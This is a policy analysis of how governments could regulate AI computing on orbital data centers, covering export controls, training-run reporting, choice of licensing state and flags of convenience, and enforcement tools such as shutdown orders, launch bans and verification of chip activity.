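Launching an item into space is not an export, so an American operator needs no export license to launch advanced chips from Florida. The satellite remains under American jurisdiction and control, much as a data center in Texas would, so the rule is mainly a problem when someone else takes over the satellite or uses it remotely.

Transferring ownership, registration or control of an American satellite in orbit counts as an export if the recipient is in, or a national of, a country under a US arms embargo. China is under such an embargo, so an American company could not avoid the chip rules by selling a working satellite to a Chinese buyer. Gulf states such as the United Arab Emirates are not under one, although their companies have generally needed licenses to import the most advanced chips. Read literally, the rules might let one of these companies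 take over an ordinary computing satellite in orbit without such a license. The Commerce Department could close this gap by changing its definition of an export.

Remote access is harder to control. A Chinese company can train a model on a chip it doesn't own by renting time on it over the internet, and the Commerce Department has traditionally treated renting out computing power as a service rather than an export. In May 2025 the department warned American companies that they may still need a license to train a model for a company headquartered in China if they know the model will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This rule governs the help that Americans give, so it should apply to processors in orbit as well as on the ground.

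Another method is to require a license for chips that will serve particular foreign customers. That can work for a data center in Malaysia, because someone has to export the chips there or keep them there under American rules. A rule that applied only after an export might miss chips launched from Florida. To cover them, the rule would have to refer to the customer or to the American company providing the service. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department express authority over remote use of controlled technology.

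In January 2024, the department also proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finishing the rule. The proposed requirements resembled the first two conditions in the example at the start of this section, and they didn't depend on a space license.

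### Rules that follow the company

In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial readiness, that required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The trillion-parameter model described earlier would have used 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the reporting threshold. California's 2025 law on advanced AI developers also uses 10²⁶. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵, so a developer offering that model in Europe would have to notify the European Commission.

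These rules apply to whoever develops the model, even if the processors are in orbit. Some laws on stored data also apply regardless of where the hardware is. Renzler (2026), in *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth*, notes that since 2018 American law enforcement has been able to demand data from service providers wherever they store it, and concludes that this would include data in an orbital data center launched from the United States. A company's presence in the United States probably matters more than its launch site, because a court can order its staff to produce the data and punish them if they refuse.

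A government that wants training reports would therefore do better to write a law for AI developers than to stretch the FCC's powers. Space licenses could still help enforce that law. If a developer failed to report a large training run, officials could compare its statements with the number of processors on its launch manifests, though they could not prove what those processors had done.

### Whether regulators want conditions

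The current administration has mostly been removing requirements. On September 30, 2026, the FCC voted to exempt space activities from some federal environmental rules (Jewett, *FCC Continues Deregulation Push with Environmental Regulations and More Spectrum*, 2026). The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study the effects of "major Federal actions" before approving them. A draft of the order excluded the launch, deployment and operation of satellites from that category (FCC, *Modernizing the Commission's National Environmental Policy Act Rules*, 2026).

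SpaceX, Amazon and a coalition of other satellite operators had asked for an exemption from review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), according to Broadband Breakfast's *Satellite Operators Urge FCC to Exempt Them From NEPA Review*. The attorneys general of 17 states and the District of Columbia opposed the proposal. The FCC had some legal support, since Congress narrowed the act in 2023 and the Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom in 2025 to decide what to study. The exemption doesn't remove any power over AI, because NEPA only requires agencies to examine environmental effects. But having just dropped environmental review of satellites, the FCC is unlikely to take up review of their AI models.

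The FAA must promote commercial launches as well as keep them safe, which encourages similar caution. An official who proposed an AI condition would have to explain why it justified delaying an industry that the agency is supposed to help. Congress once gave the FAA both duties in aviation too, but it removed the duty to promote airlines in 1996, after the crash of ValuJet Flight 592 killed 110 people. It left the duty to promote space launches in place.

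Competition with China strengthens these incentives. The FCC has already cited American leadership in AI as a reason to approve Starmind. When it adopted new licensing rules in July, Carr (2026) wrote of a "golden age of space innovation" in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*. Regulators who see a larger fleet as a national advantage will be reluctant to add terms that might slow its growth or push a company to operate elsewhere.

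Even so, the government has imposed strict terms when it saw a security threat, as it did with Momentus and the Pacific cable. In both cases, officials could cite a foreign power, and the companies could comply without giving up their main business.

The first AI condition in a space license would probably concern foreign customers, such as a ban on computing for the Chinese military. SpaceX would have little reason to fight the ban, since export law already limits some such work and the company sells to the Pentagon. Conditions on the safety of American models would need a different kind of administration or a serious accident. Biden ordered AI developers to report safety information about their models, but his successor revoked the order within 15 months. Starmind's license, by contrast, lasts 15 years from the start of service and will probably outlast several administrations.

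## Whether an operator can choose another licensing state

An American license condition on AI would achieve little if the operator could get its license from a government that imposed no such condition. How much the operator would gain by moving depends on which laws would still apply to it after the move. Some commentators argue that it would not need to move, because already no country can effectively enforce its laws on computing in orbit.

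### Whether orbit is a legal vacuum

JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026), a commentary by the AI governance advocate Vishal Sharma, makes that argument. Sharma accepts that the United States keeps jurisdiction over SpaceX's satellites, and that Indian or European privacy law still covers the data of Indian or European users. But he argues that nobody could enforce those privacy laws, because a court can't seize a server in orbit, an auditor can't board it, and the treaties don't oblige a satellite's home state to enforce another country's privacy rules. He calls such satellites "Legal Ghost Ships". Bloomberg Law's *With Low-Earth Orbit Data Centers, Privacy Risks Go Beyond Space* also assumes that no one nation's laws govern personal data in space, although it adds that companies may have to comply with several countries' privacy laws.

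Lupi and de Sá e Frade (2026) take the opposite view in *In orbit*, an International Bar Association article, arguing that orbital data centers are "not in a regulatory vacuum". They say the first set of rules, on licensing, supervision, cybersecurity and sanctions, comes from the state of registry. European laws on data, network security and AI may also apply, depending on what the operator does and whom it serves. They acknowledge some gaps. For example, it is unsettled whether processing Europeans' data on a satellite registered elsewhere counts as sending the data abroad, which would require extra safeguards.

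The treaty supports Lupi and de Sá e Frade on jurisdiction, because Article VIII explicitly gives it to the state of registry. Sharma is right that having jurisdiction over a server isn't the same as being able to reach it. But a court that can't seize a satellite can still freeze the operator's bank accounts or punish its managers, as Brazil's dispute with Starlink showed. An operator with staff and customers in several countries is more likely to be subject to an excess of overlapping laws than to escape regulation.

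Article VI of the United Nations' *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (the Outer Space Treaty) gives the job of supervising a satellite to "the appropriate State Party". Sharma also makes the common mistake of writing that Article VI gives this job to the "Launching State". Article VII makes launching states liable for damage. Morgan Lewis' *Exploring the Legal Frontier of Space and Satellite Innovation* (2025) blurs the same distinction when it suggests that the country of launch may bear "primary legal responsibility" for data privacy in orbit. If India launches a British company's satellite, India may have to pay if the satellite damages someone's house, but the launch alone doesn't give India the duty to supervise the computing.

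Governments have interpreted "appropriate" differently. In 2012 von der Dunk found that Britain licensed the space activities of its own nationals, Brazil licensed only launches from its territory, and Sweden used both territory and nationality. Belgium and the Netherlands relied mainly on territory and covered their nationals abroad only in limited cases. An operator could therefore need licenses from two countries for the same satellite or, with careful planning, from neither.

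### One company and six states

A British company owned by an American investor could launch its satellites from India, file for frequencies through Tonga, run its ground stations in Chile and sell computing to customers in Germany. Each of the six governments could then demand something from it.

| State | Connection | What it can demand | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Owner | Export licenses for American chips, compliance with sanctions, and records that the owner controls | The FCC has no role if the satellites have no radio links with the United States |
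| United Kingdom | Incorporation and registry | A space license, insurance, inspections and obedience to court orders | The equipment that controls the satellites is in Chile |
| India | Launch | Approval of the payload, and insurance | It has little left to withhold after the last launch |
| Tonga | ITU filing | Fees, and an end to harmful interference | Its filing matters little if the data travels by laser |
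| Chile | Ground stations | Station licenses, inspections and shutdowns | The company can build stations elsewhere |
| Germany | Customers | Compliance with European data and AI law | Fines are hard to collect if the company has no assets in the EU |

British law would govern the hardware. India is a launching state because the rocket leaves from its territory, and Britain is one if the company's purchase of the launch counts as Britain procuring it. The investor's nationality doesn't make the United States a launching state. India and Britain would probably agree that Britain should register the satellites. Both would remain liable for damage, and a country whose people were hurt could claim the full amount from either.

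The company is subject to British law wherever its satellites fly. American law applies to it indirectly, through its owner and its chips. If the company shipped Nvidia processors from Britain to India for launch, it might need an American export license even though no American company was involved in the shipment.

The data is subject to several laws at once. Giannoni-Crystal (2026), in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*, explains that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply on any of four grounds:

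- The company has an establishment in the EU, which can be quite small.
- It offers goods or services to people in the EU.
- It monitors their behavior.
- International law brings the place of processing under a member state's law, as with an embassy. Giannoni-Crystal argues that this could include a satellite registered in the EU.

The British company would be covered on the second ground if it sold its service directly to people in Germany. Britain's own data protection law would also apply, and American demands for evidence might too. None of these laws depends on which country the satellite is passing over.

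Enforcing them is harder. Giannoni-Crystal cites a 2024 report for the European Data Protection Board, which described enforcement against companies with no property in the EU as "very difficult, if not impossible". In 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot company with no EU presence, to suspend its service. App stores removed the app, but Italians could still use the website. Germany would have the same trouble with the British company if the company kept no money or staff in the EU. German authorities could still tell German businesses not to buy from it.

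The investor could incorporate the company in one of the many small countries with no space law. According to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025), the ITU has 194 members, but only 116 states have joined the Outer Space Treaty and 76 the Registration Convention. At least 78 states can therefore file for frequencies without having accepted the duty to supervise what their companies do in space. Of the 18 African states that operate satellites, nine have not joined the Outer Space Treaty and 13 have not ratified the Registration Convention, according to Ebruka's *African States and International Space Treaties*.

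The company would avoid the British license but would still have to deal with the other five governments. India would also have more reason to be careful, because it might be the only launching state from which a victim could realistically claim compensation. India could refuse to launch the satellites until some government agreed to supervise and register them.

### Rimsat and the Russian satellites

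*Globalization, Stateless Capitalism, and the International Political Economy of Tonga's Satellite Venture* (van Fossen, 1999) describes Rimsat, a 1990s satellite company spread across several countries, whose collapse tested which of them had real power. Rimsat had its offices in Fort Wayne, Indiana, and was legally based in Nevis, a Caribbean tax haven. A Malaysian businessman bought 45 percent of it. The company leased orbital positions from Tonga, filled them with cheap Russian satellites that the Russians controlled from their own earth station, and sold capacity to broadcasters in India and elsewhere in Asia.

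Rimsat ran out of money in 1994. A court in Nevis appointed a receiver to run the company, but a court in Indiana refused to recognize that decision and appointed its own trustee. In September 1995 the Russians, who said Rimsat was 15 months behind on its payments, took over its last two satellites. They told Rimsat's customers to make new deals with Moscow or lose their service. An American federal court had ruled against the takeover on August 30, but the Russians replied that no American court had jurisdiction over them. Protests from the State and Commerce departments and threats from members of Congress had no effect.

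The trustee maintained that Rimsat had paid the full $20 million price of the two satellites, but that didn't help because the Russians held the control station and had few assets that an American court could reach. For an orbital data center, the location of the control center may likewise matter more in a crisis than the place of incorporation. Licensing documents don't show the risk a government takes when it lets a company license its satellites at home but steer them from abroad.

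### Flags of convenience

Shipowners have used flags of convenience to choose their regulators for most of the past century. Von der Dunk notes that the practice turned some countries with small economies into some of the world's largest shipping nations.

Vuillemey's *Evading Corporate Responsibilities* presents evidence that shipping companies use flags of convenience and other methods to avoid regulations and lawsuits. They put each ship in a separate subsidiary, so that a victim can sue only a company with one asset, and they often change a ship's flag for its last voyage to the scrapyard. Sanctions have added another motive for changing flags. Brunila's *Flags of Deceit* (2026) studies how Russia's sanctioned ships do this and reports that they often sailed under the traditional flags of convenience at first. Cavalcanti de Mello Filho's *From ‘Flags of Convenience’ to ‘Flags of Deceit’*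 observes that governments came to accept open registries, which register foreign-owned ships, despite early doubts.

*Flags of Convenience and the Commercial Space Flight Industry* (Taghdiri, 2015) argues that international law is inadequate to prevent flags of convenience in space. The Registration Convention requires very little. A state has to report who launched the object, when and where, along with its orbit and "general function". For a data center, "computing" would probably be enough. Unlike the law of the sea, the convention doesn't require a genuine link between the state and the object, and it sets no safety standards.

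A spacecraft's registration can already change which law applies to it. The Space Review's *Patent rights and flags of convenience in outer space* warns of a loophole in American patent law. The statute covering inventions used on American spacecraft generally exempts any spacecraft on a foreign register. A company might therefore avoid an American patent by having another launching state register its satellite. An AI rule that applied only to American-registered satellites would have the same weakness.

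A satellite operator has less choice of registry than a shipowner, who can approach any open registry. Under the Registration Convention, only a launching state can register a satellite. To use a country's register, an operator has to launch from its territory, use its launch facilities, or persuade its government to count as having procured the launch.

Launching states also face more liability than flag states. When a ship causes damage, the owner is normally liable and the flag state rarely pays. A launching state is liable for damage its companies cause, in principle without limit. Governments pass some of this cost on to operators, and von der Dunk found that their terms differed in 2012. France required operators to repay up to about €60 million per launch, leaving taxpayers to cover the rest of any larger claim. Sweden expected operators to repay everything unless there were special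 reasons not to. A small country could attract operators with a low cap, but it could then owe large sums for damage caused by a fleet of thousands of satellites.

This financial risk should discourage states from accepting dangerous satellites, but much less from accepting dangerous computing, because the liability treaties probably wouldn't cover the harm. A small state could require an excellent debris plan without asking operators about AI.

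### Changing registry after launch

Neither the Outer Space Treaty nor the Registration Convention has a procedure for moving a satellite from one country's register to another's, whereas a ship can change flags between voyages. In 2007 the UN General Assembly recommended that states report any change in who supervises a satellite, but the recommendation isn't binding.

Governments have transferred satellite registrations by agreement. When Britain returned Hong Kong to China in 1997, it removed four satellites belonging to Hong Kong companies from its register, and China added them to its own. China had launched all four, so it was already a launching state and clearly entitled to register them.

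Sales to companies in other countries are more complicated. In 2003 the Netherlands told the United Nations that it was neither the launching state nor the state of registry for certain satellites that New Skies, a Dutch company, operated. It nevertheless accepted responsibility for their operation and claimed jurisdiction and control over them. This was a sensible way to avoid a gap in supervision, but it depended on the Netherlands being willing to take responsibility.

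An operator that wanted to move its existing satellites to another country's jurisdiction would need help from the government it was leaving. Britain agreed to give up the Hong Kong satellites, but if the United States refused to remove a satellite from its register, the satellite would stay under American jurisdiction, whoever bought it. The operator could more easily register its next generation of satellites in another country. Since the satellites last five years, it could move a whole fleet that way fairly quickly.

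### Tonga's orbital slots

Tonga, a Pacific country of about 100,000 people, made the best-known attempt by a small state to sell its rights in space. Van Fossen reports that in 1985 the FCC, the American regulator, withdrew permission for two satellite positions from a company founded by Mats Nilson because it lacked the money to use them. In 1987 Nilson began lobbying Tonga's king to claim positions for the country. In 1990 Tonga filed for 16 positions in geostationary orbit, almost 9 percent of the 180 then thought usable. A private company, Tongasat, acted as the government's exclusive agent, and the king's daughter was its largest shareholder. Tongasat hoped to rent out each position for about $2 million a year.

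Intelsat, the intergovernmental organization that dominated satellite communications, objected that Tonga was hoarding orbital positions for speculation. In 1991 Tonga and the ITU's registration board agreed that Tonga could keep six positions if it gave up the rest, and it later added three more. China placed its Apstar 1 satellite near one of Tonga's positions in 1994, then agreed to move it to another Tongan position and pay rent. But Tonga could not keep others out by force. Indonesia put a satellite in one of Tonga's positions in the early 1990s, and Tonga later accused Indonesia of jamming the signals there.

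By the early 2000s, Tonga was working to keep its orbital slots. Satellite Today's *Tonga Maneuvers To Save Slot* (2003) reported that Tongasat had bought an old satellite, renamed it ESIAFI-1 and moved it to one of the slots, where skeptics could call it a placeholder. In 2017, *Satellite Development in Tonga*, by a government engineer named Moala, reported that Tongasat had lost its exclusive rights.

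SpaceX may be Tonga's most valuable client. De Selding reports in *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home* that the company made an ITU filing through Tonga in October 2023 for a system called ESIAFI II, at altitudes of 350 to 614 kilometers. The system's frequencies are far above the bands that the ITU's deployment milestones cover, so SpaceX could probably preserve the filing for all 29,988 satellites by putting one suitable satellite into service by October 2030.

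An operator can file for frequencies through one state and get its main license from another. SpaceX, for example, used Norway for one of its Starlink filings but still needs the FCC's permission to operate its American satellites and ground stations. Filing through another state gives an operator more options at the ITU, where an earlier or better-placed filing is valuable, but it doesn't replace the other permissions the operator needs.

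Other countries have tried the same business. Connectivity Business News reported that Kypros Satellites had acquired rights to 19 of Cyprus's orbital positions and leased some to NewSat, an Australian startup. NewSat collapsed in 2015 without launching its main satellite, Jabiru-1.

### Rwanda's 327,320 satellites

Rwanda's 2021 filing was for a fleet in low orbit, so it is closer to the plans for orbital data centers. Space in Africa's *Rwanda has submitted ITU filing for 27 orbital shells of 327,320 satellites* (2021) adds that a filing that August under the name of a company, Marvel Space Communications, had failed. The heads of the African Union's and South Africa's space agencies told Space Intel Report that the new filing surprised them. Rwanda's space agency said it wanted to make the country a hub for Africa's space industry, according to the Rwandan newspaper The New Times.

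The company behind the filing was E-Space, founded by Greg Wyler, who had earlier founded OneWeb. Advanced Television's *Wyler now involved with 400,000+ satellites* (2023) reports that E-Space launched three demonstration satellites on a Rocket Lab rocket in May 2022. The filing covered about 327,000. In November 2022, Saudi Arabia added the company to its satellite registry, which allowed E-Space to carry communications there.

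Rwanda's filing for E-Space will lapse in the autumn of 2028 unless the company brings the frequencies into use. If the frequencies are in bands with deployment milestones, E-Space will have to deploy more than 32,700 satellites by late 2030 to keep the whole filing. So far Rwanda has gained publicity and a place in the queue for frequencies, but it has not shown that a small state can supervise a fleet that large or would be required to.

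### The proposal for a digital flag state

Some in the industry want the state of registry to have more authority over data. Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026) is by Joseph Yaffe, chief operating officer and chief legal officer of Aetherflux, a space company that would benefit from simpler rules. Yaffe worries that a bank's lawyers won't approve computing in orbit if the data might count as exported each time the satellite passes over another country.

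He proposes that, for privacy and export control, governments treat a satellite as the territory of the state that licensed it. Other countries' data laws would apply only at ground stations, where data enters or leaves orbit. Passing over a country would never bring the data under that country's laws. To qualify, an operator would have to use cryptographic attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report that nobody has tampered with it.

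The third part is sound but solves a small problem. A country has no sovereignty over the orbits above it, and whether the main privacy laws apply depends on the people or companies involved. A government could remove any remaining doubt about exports by publishing guidance.

The second part would be much harder to get other governments to accept. The GDPR applies to Europeans' data at every stage of processing, and the EU is unlikely to suspend it while the data is in orbit because the United States prefers a different rule. The United States can decide how its own law treats American satellites, but it would need a treaty to bind other governments.

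The proposal would also make flags of convenience more attractive. At present, an operator that registers its satellites in a lax state still has to obey the data laws of its customers' countries. If only the state of registry's law applied in orbit, the operator could avoid those laws there. Attestation wouldn't fix this, because it can show that a processor is genuine and intact without showing that its work is legal.

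The first part could be useful for compute governance, because it would settle whether an American rule on data centers applied to American satellites. But Congress could also settle that in the rule itself.

Sharma proposes basing rules on what a system does, wherever it is. He would require orbital hardware to carry built-in software that proves the hardware complies with the law. That would avoid the problem of operators choosing their licensing state, but it would need wide international agreement and a reliable way to verify computing remotely. He also wants the United Nations to reserve some orbits as shared "International Data Commons". The countries now competing to fill those orbits have little reason to support this.

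### What makes it hard to leave

Many operators remain subject to their home country's law when they work abroad, but in the United States this depends on the statute. The launch statute and the law on satellite images both apply to Americans who operate from other countries. Von der Dunk reads the Communications Act as covering transmissions from American territory and from stations under American jurisdiction, but not people merely because they are American. On that reading, an American investor could set up a foreign company whose satellites never exchanged radio signals with the United States, and the FCC would have no authority over them.

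A company that chose another licensing state couldn't license its own ground stations in the United States or easily sell computing to the Pentagon. American regulators would still have leverage over it if it used Starlink, SpaceX's rockets or American chips.

The need for access to rich markets also limits an operator's choice, and Europe may tighten that limit. Lupi and de Sá e Frade point to a provision in the draft EU Space Act that would let companies provide space-based data in the EU only if it came from satellites on an EU register. The EU would use this register to enforce its rules, and it would be separate from the national registers that determine jurisdiction under the treaty. They think the provision may cover companies that store and process data in orbit. If so, an operator with a license from Tonga would have to meet the same European requirements as one with a license from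 France.

These constraints limit a large commercial operator more than a small one. Starmind needs frequent launches, a worldwide relay network and customers who can pay for a million satellites, and no small state can offer those. A developer training one model on a few dozen satellites would need far less. It could register them in a state that attracts little scrutiny, use a single ground station, and keep few assets within reach of a hostile government.

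### Competition for operators

Governments have good reasons to compete for this business. Tonga wanted to collect rent, and Rwanda wanted to build an industry. Space Intel Report says that Liechtenstein's regulator has backed the British company Open Cosmos's claim that it can build a broadband fleet in time for ITU deadlines in 2026 and 2028. If the company misses those deadlines, Liechtenstein could lose filings that would be hard to replace. LaRivee and Petit (2026), in the Atlantic Council article *In space, everyone can hear you stream*, advise states to write clearer rules and defend their companies in international disputes, partly because this would attract investment. Clear rules can also be strict, and a bank choosing where to process its data might prefer a strict regulator that it trusts.

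The Gulf states are more serious rivals to the United States than Tonga or Rwanda. They have capital, growing AI industries and governments that could be large customers themselves. LaRivee and Petit cite reports that Gulf investors bought $15 billion to $17 billion of shares in SpaceX's stock offering, and note that Saudi money has also gone into Chinese space companies. A Gulf government could pay for a fleet, procure its launches, register it and set its operating terms. It would still need rockets and advanced chips from the United States or China, so its freedom would depend on how much either country wanted its business.

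Competition can also weaken American terms without any operator leaving. The FCC approved Starmind in less than ten months, reportedly without conditions on computing. While the United States offers terms like those, an American company has little to gain by going abroad. If a later administration tried to add AI conditions, operators could threaten to license their next satellites in another country. SpaceX would have trouble carrying out that threat, since its launch sites, much of its workforce and its military contracts are American. A startup with foreign investors could do so more easily, but it would probably still want to buy launches from SpaceX.

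## What authority remains after launch

A government can't physically reach a working orbital data center, so it can change what the data center does only by getting the operator to send the command, or by penalizing refusal heavily enough that the operator gives in. Either approach requires people, money or equipment within the government's reach on Earth. But if a government stops the launch of replacement satellites, the fleet shrinks whether or not the operator cooperates.

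### Orders to the satellites and pressure on the company

An order to stop computing would do the least lasting damage. The operator could turn off the processors by remote command and leave the navigation and thrusters running to avoid collisions. If a court later canceled the order, the operator could restart the processors. Disposing of the satellites would be permanent. In the technical attachment to its FCC application, SpaceX said each satellite would keep enough propellant to reenter the atmosphere or climb to a disposal orbit, so SpaceX could carry out a disposal order.

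American officials would normally need a court to enforce a shutdown against a company that resisted. The president has a broader power under section 706 of the Communications Act. After proclaiming a war or another national emergency, the president can close radio stations under US jurisdiction or put them under government control. Starlink's satellites are radio stations, so a president could probably order them to stop relaying Starmind's data. It is less clear whether the section covers Starmind's processors, because they aren't radio equipment.

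The table compares the main measures, assuming that the government has legal authority for each.

| Measure | If the operator complies | If the operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown order | Computing stops within minutes or hours, and the satellites stay under control | Computing continues while the government goes to court |
| License revocation | The operator stops using its radios and launching satellites, and probably disposes of the fleet | The satellites can keep computing and sending data by laser until a relay company cuts them off |
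| Fine | The company pays, and may treat the fine as a cost of doing business | The government takes whatever money it can find in its territory |
| Prosecution of managers or staff | They change how the fleet operates to avoid a trial or a harsher sentence | Those within reach may go to prison, while others run the fleet from abroad |
| Seizure of ground assets | Staff help the government take over the control center | The government holds the building but may lack the codes to command the satellites |
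| Refusal of further launches | The fleet shrinks as satellites wear out | The fleet shrinks just as fast, unless another country launches replacements |

A court can keep increasing the fine for disobeying its order. In 2008 Yahoo was resisting an order from a secret American court to hand over users' data. The government asked the court to fine the company $250,000 a day and double the amount every week, and Yahoo complied while it appealed. Such a fine would total about $1.8 billion after ten weeks, far more than the FCC can fine a company for a single violation.

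Prosecutors can also act against individuals. An executive who willfully broke American export or sanctions law could face up to 20 years in prison, compared with one year for a first criminal violation of the Communications Act. In August 2024 French police arrested Pavel Durov, the head of the messaging service Telegram, over crimes that people had committed through it. The next month Telegram, which is based in Dubai, said it would give authorities users' phone numbers and internet addresses in response to valid legal requests. Durov said little had changed, but the timing suggests that France influenced the company by arresting him, without needing to touch its servers.

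Taking over the control center is harder than arresting a manager. Forethought calls ground systems the weak link in an orbital data center's security, and cites a 2022 hack of Viasat's network that disabled thousands of modems across Europe. A government with a court order could also take control through the ground systems, but only if it got the codes that the satellites accept. An operator that expected trouble could keep a second control center in another country. Similarly, the Russians who controlled Rimsat's satellites from their own station ignored an American court.

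SpaceX has too much in the United States to defy the government openly. It would more likely challenge an order in court, and its fleet could keep working for months or years if a judge suspended the order during the case. A foreign operator with no American staff or bank accounts could ignore such an order. The United States would then have to ask the operator's home government for help, or cut the operator off from its suppliers and customers.

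### How fast a fleet shrinks without launches

A halt in launches doesn't require anyone to obey a command in orbit. Suppose a fleet has N satellites of evenly spread ages, each satellite works for L years, and launches stop. After t years, the number still working is:

satellites remaining = N × (1 − t ÷ L)

If satellites last five years, 80 percent of the fleet remains one year after the last launch, 40 percent after three years and none after five. A fleet of one million would need 200,000 replacements a year to stay at full size. If satellites last ten years, it would need 100,000 a year, and half the fleet would still be working five years after the last launch.

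Computing capacity falls faster, because chips fail inside satellites that still work. Forethought takes its 9 percent annual failure rate from a cluster of Nvidia processors run by Meta on the ground. At that rate, a five-year-old satellite has lost about 38 percent of its chips. Once launches stop, a fleet has no young satellites to make up for the old ones. As a share of its capacity on the day of the last launch, the fleet has:

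capacity remaining = (0.91^t − 0.91^L) ÷ (1 − 0.91^L)

The table applies both formulas to one million satellites that all started with the same chips.

| Years without launches | Satellites, five-year life | Capacity, five-year life | Satellites, ten-year life | Capacity, ten-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 800,000 | 76% | 900,000 | 85% |
| 3 | 400,000 | 34% | 700,000 | 60% |
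| 5 | 0 | 0% | 500,000 | 38% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

A five-year satellite lifespan is a reasonable assumption for Starmind, but SpaceX doesn't seem to have committed to it. Introl, a data center contractor, lists that figure in a table of SpaceX's projections. Forethought uses it because it matches the lifespan of Starlink's satellites.

An operator under pressure could try to run its satellites for longer. Forethought assumes that solar cells lose 8 percent of their output each year, and makes the panels about 50 percent larger at launch so that they still deliver full power in the fifth year. At that rate, they would deliver about two-thirds of full power in the tenth. The thrusters are a firmer limit, because Starlink's are rated for five years, but above about 700 kilometers the air is so thin that a satellite needs little thrust to stay in orbit.

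Chips absorb radiation faster in higher orbits. When Google tested its AI processors with a proton beam, the first memory irregularities appeared at a dose that a shielded chip would take about 13 years to absorb at 550 kilometers. Forethought's figures imply that a chip at 800 kilometers would absorb that dose in one to two years. The test caused no permanent failures even at more than seven times that dose, and thicker shielding is fairly cheap. Still, the computers in Starmind's highest orbits, near 1,000 kilometers, may wear out before the satellites do.

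Chips also lose commercial value while they still work. Forethought estimates that computing per watt improves five- to tenfold every few years. A satellite has a fixed amount of power, so after a few years without launches the fleet would do only a fifth to a tenth of the work that new chips could do with the same electricity. Paying customers would leave for better hardware elsewhere. A developer who only wanted to keep an existing model running would care much less.

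### How much control replacement gives

This leverage is substantial because a large fleet needs many launches. According to Quartz (2026), SpaceX's first computing satellite, AI1, uses an average of 120 kilowatts for computing. Forethought estimates that the 145 Starship launches now allowed each year could carry about half a gigawatt of computing, or roughly 4,200 satellites like AI1. If each satellite lasts five years, SpaceX could maintain no more than about 21,000 under the present limit. Maintaining a million would take around 7,000 launches a year, or 19 a day, so the fleet could not get near its licensed size unless regulators kept raising the limit.

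SpaceX doesn't yet depend on such approvals, because Starship had reached orbit only twice by December 2026, according to Canales. In its March reply to objectors, SpaceX said it would start with far fewer satellites than the license allows, study how launches and reentries affect the atmosphere, and make any necessary changes before expanding. During that stage, a regulator could limit the fleet's growth without switching off anything customers already use.

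Stopping launches is also a more believable threat than a shutdown, because customers would have time to move and the government could lift the ban if the operator changed course. But a launch ban works too slowly to be useful in an emergency. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needed 100 megawatts for about three weeks. About 830 AI1 satellites could supply that power, if the links between them were fast enough. A fleet of one million satellites with evenly spread ages would still have 830 working until the last few days of the fifth year after launches stopped.

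A fast-growing fleet has a larger share of young satellites, so a halt to launches takes longer to affect it. If satellites last five years and an operator had launched its whole fleet at a steady rate over the past two, every satellite would still be working three years after the last launch, and half would remain after four. An operator could also delay the decline by keeping spare satellites in orbit with their processors off. The calculation of steady decline best fits a mature fleet, which a government would also be most reluctant to let run down.

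Governments that can block launches hold most of the leverage. Brazil or Germany could close its market to Starmind but could not stop SpaceX from replacing its satellites. In the United States, the FAA would mostly decide whether to block replacements, because the FCC's 15-year license can cover several generations of satellites. In a further notice of proposed rulemaking attached to its July licensing order, the FCC took up "renewal and replacement expectancies", the degree to which operators can count on permission to continue. If the FCC gave operators firmer expectations, it would have less power to refuse renewals and replacements.

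### What outsiders can observe

A large satellite in low orbit is nearly impossible to hide. SpaceX says its satellites will estimate their own positions, and that it will publish their predicted orbits and planned maneuvers on a company website and share them through Space-Track, a US military website for satellite operators. Other governments can check those reports with radar and telescopes.

An observer could also measure a satellite's solar panels to estimate its electrical power and, roughly, its computing power. Based on Forethought's figures, the newest Starlink design generates about 196 watts per square meter of panel. At that rate, AI1 would need around 610 square meters to supply 120 kilowatts. The estimate would be too low if a satellite's solar cells were more efficient than Starlink's.

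A government might be able to use a satellite's heat to tell whether its processors are still running after a shutdown order. Heat is harder to disguise than radio traffic, because processors turn almost all their electricity into heat and the satellite has to radiate it into space. SpaceX acknowledged to the FCC that infrared telescopes can detect this waste heat. The measurement would be difficult, because sunlight also warms the satellite and the operator can turn its radiators away from an observer.

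Radio monitoring would add little, because Starmind's own radios should usually be silent and Starlink's signals also carry ordinary internet traffic.

None of these observations shows what the chips are computing. Two satellites could give off the same heat while one answers customers' questions and the other trains a prohibited model. A group of satellites that ran hot for weeks and exchanged little data with the ground would look suspicious because training fits that pattern, but a long climate simulation fits it too. The data sent over laser links between satellites might reveal which kind of work they were doing, but outsiders would have trouble intercepting such narrow beams, and the operator would probably encrypt the data.

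### Reports, records and hardware checks

A rule about computing would therefore have to rely on information from the operator. The simplest rule would require operators to report every training run above a certain size. By checking these reports against launch manifests and the satellites' power, regulators could catch claims that the hardware could not support, but not false descriptions of the work.

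Records on the ground would be better evidence. They would include engineers' plans for training runs, records of the data they bought or collected, and their messages about the results, along with customers' contracts and bills. An investigator with a warrant could examine these records without access to the satellite, and an employee could report a violation. The computers' activity logs might exist only in orbit, so the rule would have to require the operator to keep copies on Earth.

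Inspections before launch could confirm what hardware a satellite carries, but probably not what models it will run. Forethought suggests launching satellites without models on board and uploading the models later over an encrypted link, to protect them from theft on the ground. Inspectors at the launch site would then have no models to examine.

Built-in hardware checks are meant to fill that gap. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would later give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would repeat short parts of it to check that the results matched the snapshots. They would also examine a sample of the chips for tampering, which they could not do in orbit.

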